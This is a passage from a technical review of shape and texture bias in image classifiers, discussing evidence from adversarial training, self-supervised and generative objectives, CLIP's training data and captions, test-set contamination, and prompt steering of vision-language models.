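Silhouettes help to separate these interpretations because they have no competing texture. Gavrikov and colleagues tested their networks on the 160 silhouettes and 160 line drawings from the original texture-bias study. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 48% to 61% on silhouettes (20 more pictures), but only from 24% to 26% on line drawings (3 more). Reduced reliance on texture doesn't easily explain the gain on silhouettes, although a flat black interior is also a surface and may mislead a standard network.

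The gap between silhouettes and line drawings also fits the idea that the two benchmarks disagree because REFINED-BIAS draws shapes as thin lines, while cue-conflict images keep broad masses. If so, the network has become somewhat more sensitive to coarse shape and somewhat less sensitive to fine texture. It has probably not learned much about how an object's parts fit together, since adversarial training hardly improved scores on the anagram test.

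Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training made hidden units respond to simpler patterns, such as textures and colours, instead of objects. Units that detect textures could also be very useful for classifying by shape. These findings don't fit a simple change from texture to shape either.

The result from Kim and colleagues is weaker evidence of no effect than it first appears. The networks trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 differ by less than one point in ImageNet accuracy, yet their shape sensitivities are 0.66 and 0.51. A gap this large between neighbouring budgets suggests that sensitivity varies considerably between training runs, and the comparison includes only one standard network. Two other tests that Kim and colleagues ran on the same networks gave conflicting results on whether the balance changed. The test from *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus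 Texture Bias in Machines* showed no significant change (p = 0.47), but the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues did (p = 2.0 × 10⁻⁶).

A more decisive experiment would train several networks at each perturbation budget, including zero, and test them on the same objects shown as solid silhouettes, thick outlines and thin outlines. If sensitivity to solid shapes rose with the budget, adversarial training would have made the networks better at using shape. The experiment could also include networks trained on blurred or noisy images that had lost as much texture sensitivity as the adversarially trained ones. If their shape bias on cue-conflict images rose by the same amount while their shape sensitivity stayed flat, losing texture sensitivity would be enough to produce the rise in shape bias.

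### Transfer to other tasks

The networks with different perturbation budgets come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). Salman, Ilyas and colleagues adapted adversarially pretrained networks to other classification tasks and found that they often outperformed standard ones, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet. But the budget affects frequency use and texture sensitivity as well as shape bias, so better transfer doesn't by itself show that shape bias was responsible.

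## Self-supervised and generative training

ImageNet's labels might cause texture bias, since telling its many dog breeds apart often requires using the texture of their coats. Self-supervised learning can help test this explanation because it replaces the labels with a task made from the images. But some cues are also more useful than others for the new task, which usually comes with its own augmentation.

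### What each objective rewards

In rotation prediction, a network learns to identify whether a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. An elephant's outline shows the angle because its legs point down in an upright photograph, but a patch of its skin looks much the same at every angle.

Contrastive learning starts by making two randomly altered copies, called views, of every photograph. Two views of the same photograph are a positive pair, and views of different photographs are negative pairs. The network converts each view into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists of a positive pair more similar and those of negative pairs less similar. In SimCLR, a widely used version, the loss for view i and its positive partner j is:

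ℓ(i, j) = −ln [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

The similarity s is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. τ is a small constant, and the sum runs over every view k in the batch except i. Hermann and colleagues trained SimCLR with batches of 4,096 photographs, so each view had one positive partner and 8,190 negatives. If τ is 0.1, a partner with a similarity of 0.9 adds about 3,000 times as much to the sum as a negative with a similarity of 0.1. MoCo, another contrastive method, takes its negatives from a queue.

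A cue lowers this loss if both views contain it and most other photographs don't, so the alterations largely determine which cues help. If one crop shows an elephant's ear and the other its leg, they share the skin texture but not the outline. They also share the colour, which would be even easier to match, so SimCLR distorts the colours. It also blurs the views, which makes fine texture a less reliable cue.

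Self-distillation, the method behind DINO, needs no negative pairs. A student network and a teacher network receive different crops of a photograph, and each produces probabilities for a set of categories that nobody has defined in advance. The student learns to match the teacher:

loss = −Σ P_teacher(c) · ln P_student(c)

The sum runs over the categories c. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks could match by giving every image the same output, so DINO continually rebalances the teacher's output to prevent this. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones. Training the student to match its output for an elephant's ear to the teacher's output for most of the elephant may help it learn how parts belong to objects, although it could again use the skin as a clue.

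Masked autoencoders hide a large fraction of an image's patches at random and learn to reconstruct them from the visible ones (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). In a picture of an elephant, the model must continue the wrinkles to fill a gap in the flank and the outline to fill a gap at the edge. Surfaces cover more of most pictures than edges do, so this objective probably rewards local detail more than overall shape.

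### Separating the objective from the augmentation

These tasks don't teach a network the class names, so Hermann and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers on labelled ImageNet photographs before testing the networks on cue-conflict images. The table also includes exemplar training, which teaches a network to produce similar representations for eight cropped and often greyscale copies of a photograph. Another objective in the table, BigBiGAN, trains a network to generate images from numerical codes and to recover the code from an image. The last four columns are for ResNet-50.

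| Objective | Shape bias, AlexNet | Shape bias | Matches shape | Matches texture | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, SimCLR's augmentation | – | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 76.3% |
| SimCLR | – | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| Rotation | 47.0% | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 44.4% |
| BigBiGAN | – | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% | 55.4% |
| Supervised | 29.8% | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
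| Exemplar | 29.9% | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% | 41.8% |

SimCLR gives ResNet-50 a shape bias 15 points higher than ordinary supervised training does, but 3.4 points lower than supervised training with the same augmentation and schedule as SimCLR (first row). The second comparison isolates the effect of the contrastive objective, and Hermann and colleagues conclude that the augmentation mattered more than the objective. The labels also helped the supervised network in the first row to recognise both cues, since it matched the shape more often than SimCLR did, and the texture more often too.

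This control is less useful for measuring what the augmentation adds to ordinary supervised training, because it uses SimCLR's 1,000-epoch schedule. A ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs with random crops, colour distortion and blur had a shape bias of 30.7%. The control's shape bias was ten points higher, which may be due to the longer schedule or to stronger distortions.

The training objective does seem to matter for rotation. When Hermann and colleagues added random rotations to supervised training, ResNet-50's shape bias barely changed, but training the network to predict the rotation gave a shape bias of 32.3%. Both methods rotate the images in the same way, but supervised training teaches the network to ignore the angle, while rotation prediction teaches it to detect the angle. However, most of the change in ResNet-50's shape bias came from a loss of texture matches. Shape matches rose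 by less than a point, compared with four points in AlexNet.

Exemplar training gave ResNet-50 its lowest shape bias, well below that from supervised training. This may be because matching small crops encourages reliance on texture, especially as the greyscale copies make colour an unreliable cue.

Every network in the table has a shape bias below 50%, including those that learned their features without labels, so labels are unlikely to be the only cause of texture bias. They could still contribute, because the new final layers learned from ImageNet labels and could have given most weight to texture.

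### Early contrastive networks

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared eight contrastive networks with 24 supervised ones. All eight were ResNet-50s, though two of the three SimCLR versions had wider layers. Most of the contrastive networks had the strong texture bias of ordinary supervised networks. The SimCLR networks had a weaker texture bias, with shape biases of 39% to 42%, about the same as the supervised Inception-V3 (39%).

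The contrastive networks also performed within the range of the supervised ones on twelve kinds of distortion, again except for SimCLR. It did much better on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass images, although its training included none of these. Geirhos and colleagues couldn't tell whether SimCLR's objective or its augmentation was responsible. The control experiment by Hermann and colleagues suggests that augmentation explains the shape bias, but they didn't run it on these distortions.

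The networks also made similar mistakes. As noise increased, the supervised ResNet-50 classified more and more images as "knife", and three of the contrastive networks increasingly chose "clock", whereas people spread their errors across the categories. On cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes, contrastive and supervised networks agreed with each other about as closely as networks of the same type did, and much more closely than any network agreed with people.

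SimCLR's advantage depends partly on network size. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, list average accuracy over 17 sets of altered images, which include the same kinds of distortion as well as sketches and silhouettes. The supervised ResNet-50 scored 55.9%, the SimCLR version of normal width 59.6%, and the version four times as wide 67.7%. The other contrastive networks scored between 46.8% and 57.1%. Most of these early self-supervised networks did not outperform the supervised one, although *From Pixels to Prompts* says that self-supervised encoders often hold up better than supervised ones under distribution shift.

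### Contrastive and masked training in transformers

The early comparisons used CNNs and contrastive methods. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (2023), Park, Kim and colleagues compared contrastive with masked training, using the same vision transformer architecture and the same ImageNet photographs. The contrastive method was MoCo v3, introduced in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), and the masked method was SimMIM.

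They first measured attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it takes information from, weighted by how much it takes from each. It was much longer after contrastive training than after masked training, particularly in the later layers. Unexpectedly, a patch on the object and a patch elsewhere produced almost the same attention map in those layers, and the map usually traced the object's boundary. After masked training, each patch mainly used information from nearby or similar patches. DINO resembled MoCo, and two other masked methods, BEiT and MAE, resembled SimMIM. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives a similar contrast mathematically, in which contrastive learning collapses to global attention patterns and masked autoencoders learn diverse ones.

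Park and colleagues then fitted linear classifiers to the frozen networks and tested them on Stylized-ImageNet. The contrastive network was more accurate than a supervised transformer, while the masked network was less accurate than the supervised one. High-frequency noise also reduced the masked network's accuracy much more than the contrastive network's. Park and colleagues conclude that contrastive training produces a shape bias and masked training produces a texture bias. Both tests measure how well a network classifies images when texture or fine detail is unreliable, not whether it uses shape or texture when the two indicate different classes. The noise test is also indirect evidence about shape, because sharp outlines contain high frequencies too.

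The two networks in this experiment differ in augmentation as well as in objective, because contrastive training needs altered views and masked training doesn't. Hermann and colleagues solved the same problem with their extra baseline, but Park and colleagues report no masked or supervised transformer trained with MoCo's augmentation. The difference in attention distance is fairly easy to explain by the objectives, since contrastive training compares whole images and masked training predicts patches. The difference on stylised images could be due more to augmentation.

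Linear classifiers fitted to early layers were more accurate for the masked network than for the contrastive one. For the masked network, however, accuracy fell towards the final layers, which seem to specialise in reconstructing patches. Testing only the last layer may therefore underestimate what the masked network encodes. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the contrastive network still relied more on shape by these tests, but the gap was much smaller.

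The two objectives can also work together:

loss = (1 − λ) · masked loss + λ · contrastive loss

With λ = 0.2, the network trained with both contrastive and masked objectives used high frequencies in its early layers and low frequencies in its later ones. It reached 68.8% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, compared with 66.2% for contrastive training alone and 62.1% for masked training alone.

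### Current encoders

The measured shape bias of newer self-supervised encoders depends on the test. Kim and colleagues tested three contrastive ResNet-50s, trained with DINO, MoCo v3 and SimCLR v2. These models leaned significantly more towards shape than a supervised ResNet-50 on REFINED-BIAS (p = 0.009), but not on cue-conflict images (p = 0.68). Their cue-conflict shape bias of 16% to 31% is lower than that of the original SimCLR, so modern contrastive training does not guarantee a high score on that test.

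DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained with self-distillation and masked prediction on 142 million images. Kim and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to three frozen DINOv2 encoders and found a significant preference for shape in all three, on both cue-conflict images and REFINED-BIAS. This agrees with DINOv2's fairly high score on the visual anagrams (61%).

The contrast with the ResNet-50s can't be credited to self-supervision, because DINOv2 also has a different architecture and was trained on more than a hundred times as many images. A fair test would train the same transformer on the same 142 million images with labels and matching augmentation, which would be expensive. Kim and colleagues did not test DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

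### Image generators as classifiers

The highest shape biases come from text-to-image models, which are not trained to classify. Such a model estimates p(x | y), the likelihood of an image x given a description of class y. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule implies that the most probable class is the one that makes the image most likely, so the model can be used as a classifier.

Jaini and colleagues applied this idea to two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion. To classify the cat with elephant skin, the method adds random noise to the picture and asks the model to remove it, once with the prompt "A bad photo of a cat", once with "elephant", and so on for every category. It repeats this with different noise and picks the category whose reconstructions are closest to the original:

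predicted class = the y that minimises the average of w(t) · ‖x − x̂(x_t, y, t)‖²

Here x_t is the image with noise of level t, x̂ is the model's reconstruction, and the double bars denote the distance between the two images. The weight w(t) = exp(−7t) is largest when the noise is light. For Stable Diffusion, x is a compressed version of the image. Jaini and colleagues also tested Parti, which builds an image piece by piece and computes the image's likelihood directly, without adding noise. The OOD accuracies in the table are averages over the same 17 sets of altered images.

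| Model | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| Vision transformer, 22 billion weights | 87% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% |

People average 96% on the same cue-conflict images, so all three generators are about as shape-biased as people. The reconstructions of the diffusion models usually lacked the texture cue, and Jaini and colleagues suspected that learning to remove noise teaches a model to rely on low frequencies. They tested this on an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding similar noise to its training photographs:

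noisy image = √u · image + √(1 − u) · noise

u varies randomly between 0 and 1, so some photographs stay almost clean and others nearly disappear. This training raised shape bias from 21% to 57%, a much larger increase than Hermann and colleagues got with milder noise. It ran for 300 epochs instead of the usual 90, which may account for some of the increase. Adding noise to the test images as well raised shape bias to 78% but cut OOD accuracy by 14 points.

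The experiment shows that a classifier can gain a strong shape bias without learning to generate anything. Shape bias may also do little for accuracy, since OOD accuracy rose by only one point when shape bias rose by 36. But noise can't fully explain the generators' shape bias, because Parti reached 92% without learning to remove noise. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the three generators differ in size, training data, image resolution and text encoder, so no single factor accounts for their results.

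*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) attributes Imagen's high shape bias to its low resolution alone. Imagen's base model works on images of 64 × 64 pixels, so the test pictures lose much of their fine texture before the model receives them. The paper found that blurring or shrinking the test images steadily raises shape bias in ordinary classifiers. With a strong blur, a standard ResNet-101 reached 80% shape bias without further training.

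If that is right, the 99% is weak evidence about generative training. The same explanation is harder to apply to the other two generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, which received larger images (512 and 256 pixels wide, respectively).

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, removed the advantage of web-scale training data by training diffusion models and ResNets from scratch on the same images. They expected the generative objective to help because it requires a model to account for the whole image. If most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, for example, an ordinary classifier can get most of the labels right from the background. Its loss is then low, so further training does little to make it learn about the bird, which a generative model has to learn along with the background.

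The table compares a generative classifier with standard training. For the first two datasets, shifted accuracy is accuracy on the worst group, such as birds on the wrong background. For tissue, it is accuracy on images from a new hospital, and for satellite images, it is accuracy on the worst region at a later time.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, standard | Ordinary accuracy, generative | Shifted accuracy, standard | Shifted accuracy, generative |
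|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |

The generative classifier did better under every shift, by 8 to 47 points. The diffusion models also differed from the ResNets in architecture, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. On birds and satellite images, the gain under the shift is about what the generative classifier's higher ordinary accuracy would predict. Li and colleagues found a larger gain than that, called effective robustness, on hair colour and possibly on tissue. The misleading cues in these datasets include backgrounds, a person's gender and the way a hospital stains its slides, so a classifier could avoid them without preferring shape to texture.

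## Pretraining data and language supervision

Most of the networks compared so far were trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Many stronger classifiers are pretrained on collections hundreds of times larger, usually gathered from the web. They differ from a standard ResNet-50 in the number and variety of training images, the labels or captions, and often the number of weights. Any of these differences could raise shape bias or OOD accuracy, so comparing such a network with a ResNet-50 doesn't show which of them matters.

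### From one million images to one billion

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets contain sketches, stylised photographs, edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. The other twelve contain photographs with changes such as noise, blur, low contrast or rotation. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and completed 85,120 trials in total. Forty of the networks were trained on ImageNet alone, and the other twelve on more data.

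| Networks | Training images | Labels | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M (six) | 14 million | Classes of the full ImageNet | ResNets of several sizes |
| Vision transformers (two) | 14 million | Classes of the full ImageNet | Transformer |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | Labels predicted by a network | EfficientNet |
| CLIP | 400 million | Captions | Transformer |
| SWSL (two) | 940 million | Noisy labels | ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 |

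Larger training sets improved OOD accuracy more than any change of architecture. CNNs trained on 14 million images or more beat a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet still outperformed standard CNNs. Training on 14 million images improved them further, and the largest then exceeded average human accuracy. Noisy Student exceeded it by a wide margin. The human participants saw each image only briefly and would probably have done better with more time.

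The SWSL ResNet-50 gives the cleanest comparison because it uses the standard architecture, but its training images are also more varied than ImageNet's and its labels are different. In a regression over all the networks, the benefit of a larger dataset depended on the training objective. Large datasets may also include some of the test conditions. The researchers think CLIP probably trained on many greyscale and low-contrast images but few cue-conflict images.

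None of the 52 networks matched people's shape bias on the cue-conflict images. More accurate networks made errors more like people's on five image sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs. On these five sets, the networks trained on large datasets came closest to people. On the other twelve sets, more accurate networks did not make errors more like people's.

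The same study also measured error consistency, which is another way to compare the influence of data and architecture. The table gives the error consistency between a standard ResNet-50 and each of three other networks, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

| Compared with a standard ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
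| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer, same training images | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Changing the training images altered the pattern of errors more than changing the architecture did, although the difference almost disappeared on silhouettes. The researchers suggest that flexible networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts. But Stylized-ImageNet is an extreme change of data, so a milder change might matter less than a change of architecture.

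The study also tested why the contrastive method SimCLR is so robust to noise and low contrast, which the earlier comparison of contrastive networks had not explained. Supervised networks trained with SimCLR's augmentation were just as robust, so the advantage came from the augmentation.

### Number, variety and model size

Adding more images of the same kind does little to improve effective robustness, which is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy beyond what a network's ImageNet accuracy predicts. When researchers train on a random subset of a dataset, ImageNet and OOD accuracy fall together along the usual line relating the two. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) uses this finding to rule out the number of images as the cause of CLIP's robustness.

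Many images in a web collection are also redundant. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed duplicates and near-duplicates from LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 200 million scored 62.1% on ImageNet and 48.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 62.9% and 49.4% for the full collection. They then kept only the 100 million images most similar to six ImageNet test sets, and accuracy stayed about the same. This doesn't imply that the discarded images are useless for other tasks, because choosing training images by their similarity to the tests makes those tests easier.

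Training on more images doesn't always change which cues a network uses. A self-supervised ResNet-50 trained on 100 million Flickr images from the YFCC dataset had a shape bias of 0.21, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The EfficientNet tested by Burgert and colleagues depended heavily on local shape, despite its 300 million extra training images.

The effect of model size is harder to isolate. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, when the previous largest had 4 billion. This network had the 87% shape bias in the comparison by Jaini and colleagues, but it differs from a ResNet-50 in architecture and training data as well as size. Measuring the effect of size would require training small and large versions on the same images with the same recipe. Fang and colleagues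 report that CLIP's developers had already varied its architecture and size and found no effect on effective robustness.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training makes the lists for an image and its own caption similar, and the lists for an image and any other caption dissimilar. The loss for image i has the same form as SimCLR's, with a caption in place of the second view:

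ℓ(i) = −ln [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here s(i, k) is the similarity between image i and caption k, and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. τ is a fixed constant in SimCLR, but CLIP trains it along with the weights. A second loss of the same form compares each caption with all the images, and training minimises the average of the two losses. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used batches of 33,600 pairs, so each image had one correct caption and 33,599 wrong ones.

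After pretraining, CLIP can classify images without training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. Its text network encodes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of an elephant", and CLIP picks the class whose encoded phrase is most similar to the encoded image.

This objective may favour shape when the training images are varied. A photograph, a cartoon and a carved toy can all have captions containing the word "elephant". They share an outline but not a skin texture, so weights that respond to the outline lower the loss on all three. But captions also mention colours, materials and places, and the loss does not directly reward shape. If the training images were all ordinary photographs, skin texture would predict the word as well as it predicts an ImageNet label.

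Tests of which cues image-text models use are consistent with a benefit from varied training images, but they can't separate the effect of the images from that of the captions. CLIP kept as much accuracy as people did when Burgert and colleagues removed local shape. SigLIP did far better on the visual anagrams than a supervised transformer with similar ImageNet accuracy. Both models differ from the supervised networks in their training images as well as their captions.

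### The source of CLIP's robustness

A typical ImageNet network loses about 12 points of accuracy on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, while the original CLIP models lose about 6. Fang and colleagues considered five possible reasons for the difference: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions, the text prompts used in classification, and the contrastive loss.

Testing the captions required images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet-Captions contains 463,622 such images. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, and the dataset pairs them with the titles, descriptions and tags from their original pages. This text names the correct class for 94% of the images. One photograph of a payphone, for example, has the title "A Phone Call at Night" and the tags "phone" and "telephone".

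They then trained two ResNet-50s on these images, one with CLIP's method and one as an ordinary classifier. The classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet and the caption-trained network 31.5%. Replacing the captions with phrases of the form "a photo of a payphone" raised the CLIP-style network's accuracy to 50.5%, so the extra words in real captions made the task harder. With the images held constant, captions brought no effective robustness, since all these networks lay close to the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to OOD accuracy.

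Half a million captions may be too few to learn much from language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text network from the original CLIP, which had already trained on 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues next used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They first trained a vision transformer with SimCLR on the images alone. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images whose caption named exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network on these as an ordinary classifier.

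| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second network had no language model and used labels for only 11% of the images, but it came close to CLIP on both measures and had similar effective robustness. It didn't need to learn from full sentences to do this. Language still helped to assemble the data, because the captions supplied the labels and the collection included only images with English text.

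Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's advantage either. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variations of the prompt, and any that increased effective robustness also lowered ImageNet accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive networks trained on ImageNet images alone had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training images are the main cause. The comparison within YFCC is strong evidence against a special role for captions, since both networks trained on the same collection. The evidence for diversity is less direct, because YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways and no experiment varied diversity alone. The baseline also uses ImageNet accuracy, which makes networks trained on other images look more robust, as Shi and colleagues showed later. These networks were also much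 less accurate than the original CLIP, so captions might still matter at a larger scale.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* tested the related idea that CLIP's labels are simply better than ImageNet's, about 6% of which are wrong. The researchers relabelled all of ImageNet with CLIP's predictions and trained a new ResNet-50. Its OOD accuracy did not improve, whether it was trained on CLIP's top answer or its full set of probabilities. This agrees with Fang and colleagues, because relabelling leaves the images unchanged.

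In the same study, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 as its image network did very badly on the 17 sets, while the version with a vision transformer came close to human performance. OpenAI trained both with the same method, so this result is harder to reconcile with the idea that data alone explains CLIP's robustness. It may differ from Fang and colleagues' result because the 17 sets consist mostly of artificial distortions and the study measured plain accuracy, whereas Fang and colleagues used natural shifts and corrected for ImageNet accuracy. Varied images may therefore be enough for effective robustness on new photographs and drawings, while robustness to noise and similar distortions also depends on the architecture.

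### Test images in the training data

CLIP may also do well on drawings because it trained on many of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had no close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. However, sketches that resemble many others may also be easier to recognise, which could explain this difference.

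They therefore removed the most similar images and trained CLIP again. The procedure for ImageNet-Sketch was:

1. Convert every image to a list of numbers with an existing CLIP model, and measure the similarity between images by the angle between their lists.
2. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that image is.
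4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains.

After this pruning, the closest match to each sketch is no closer in LAION than in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had added ImageNet's training images to LAION beforehand. They repeated the pruning for five other test sets and for all six combined.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
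| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP scored about 36 points higher than that before pruning and 31 points higher afterwards, so the most similar images account for only about a seventh of its advantage. Pruning for ObjectNet, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-V2 removed fewer than 300,000 images and hardly changed any score, so close matches explain very little of CLIP's accuracy on unusual photographs.

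The experiment leaves most of the drawings in the training data. If ImageNet contains something fairly similar to a sketch of a dog, many LAION sketches of dogs can remain, as can sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP could combine what it learned from these with what it learned from photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have measured accuracy on a truly unfamiliar kind of image. Doing so would require removing all drawings, and it isn't obvious whether a tattoo or a sketch printed on a mug should count as one.

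*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions such as drawings and paintings, and used it to extract 57 million natural images from LAION-400M. A CLIP model trained only on these images did significantly worse on renditions. The paper concludes that the original CLIP did well on renditions because its training data contained them, not because it had an intrinsic ability to generalise to them.

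The two results are compatible. CLIP doesn't need close copies of the test sketches in its training data, but it does seem to need drawings of some kind. This weakens the claim that CLIP generalises from photographs to drawings. CLIP may still make substantial use of shape, because training on captioned drawings could make it rely more on outlines, much as training on stylised photographs with shape labels does. High accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch would then reflect both familiarity with drawings and greater use of shape, and these test sets alone can't separate the two.

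### Distortions that are rare on the web

LAION-C avoids the problem because its artificial distortions are rare on the web. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on these distortions after it had trained on two billion captioned images and then on ImageNet. Before the fine-tuning, it scored 88% on pictures with alternately brighter and darker squares, 70% on glitched pictures and 64% on pictures covered with geometric shapes, but only 51% on vertical lines, 45% on mosaics and 25% on pictures covered with stickers.

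Web-scale training provides some robustness to unfamiliar distortions, but the amount varies widely. The low scores partly result from the test design, because Li and colleagues set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or a base-size vision transformer would do no better than chance. The differences between distortions also don't show which cue the network uses. Stickers, for example, both hide parts of the outline and add misleading local detail.

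Li and colleagues also compared nine networks pretrained on the same two billion images. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C and averaged about 10 points on other OOD test sets. This suggests that networks with the same pretraining data can differ greatly in how they handle new distortions. But the LAION-C figure covers all five distortion strengths, so part of the spread may come from differences in strength rather than differences between networks.

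The LAION-C paper also reports that a representative subset of the images challenged two general-purpose multimodal models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models date from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how multimodal models perform in 2026.

### Steering a model with a prompt

CLIP compares an image with short phrases, whereas the vision-language models behind chat assistants pass the output of an image encoder to a large language model, which answers questions in words. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* examined how these models respond when texture and shape conflict. Combining the encoder with a language model had an important influence on their preferences, as did the wording of the prompt, so the preferences were not simply inherited from the encoder.

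The researchers then tried to steer the answers towards shape or texture by changing the prompt, and some models responded strongly without retraining. Altering the images, for instance by blurring away texture, can also shift the balance between the cues, but the researchers expected this to reduce accuracy a lot.

The shape bias of a steerable model therefore depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so two studies could report different values for the same model because they worded the prompt differently. Steering also requires that information about both shape and texture reaches the language model, since a prompt can't recover what the encoder has discarded. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that shape can still be decoded from networks that classify mostly by texture.

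Raising a model's shape bias with a prompt does not necessarily make it more robust. Fang and colleagues found no prompt that gave CLIP a real gain in effective robustness, but they weren't trying to favour shape, and CLIP has no language model that could follow an instruction. A useful experiment would test a steerable model on the same drawings and distorted photographs with neutral, shape-directed and texture-directed prompts. If accuracy rose only with the shape-directed prompt, that would be fairly direct evidence that using shape helps, because the weights and training data would be the same throughout.

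### Language guidance without image captions

Language can also influence a classifier trained on ordinary labelled images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of adding a pretrained language model with frozen weights.

In explicit guidance, the language model converts a written description of each class into a list of numbers. Training then encourages images from similarly described classes to have similar features:

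loss = classification loss + (λ/N²) · ‖S_v − S_l‖²

S_v is a table of the feature similarities between every pair of images in a batch of N, and S_l is a table of the similarities between their class descriptions. If the descriptions of a lion and a tiger are similar, for example, the loss is lower when the network's features for lions and tigers are similar too. The constant λ sets the strength of this guidance. The language model isn't needed after training.

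Implicit guidance passes the image features through the language model's layers before the final classifier, and uses no descriptions. The table compares both methods with standard training, using a ResNet-18. The first three rows come from networks trained on Tiny ImageNet.

| Test | Standard | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 10.6% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
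| ImageNet-A | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Faces with misleading hair colour | 61.3% | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds shown on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

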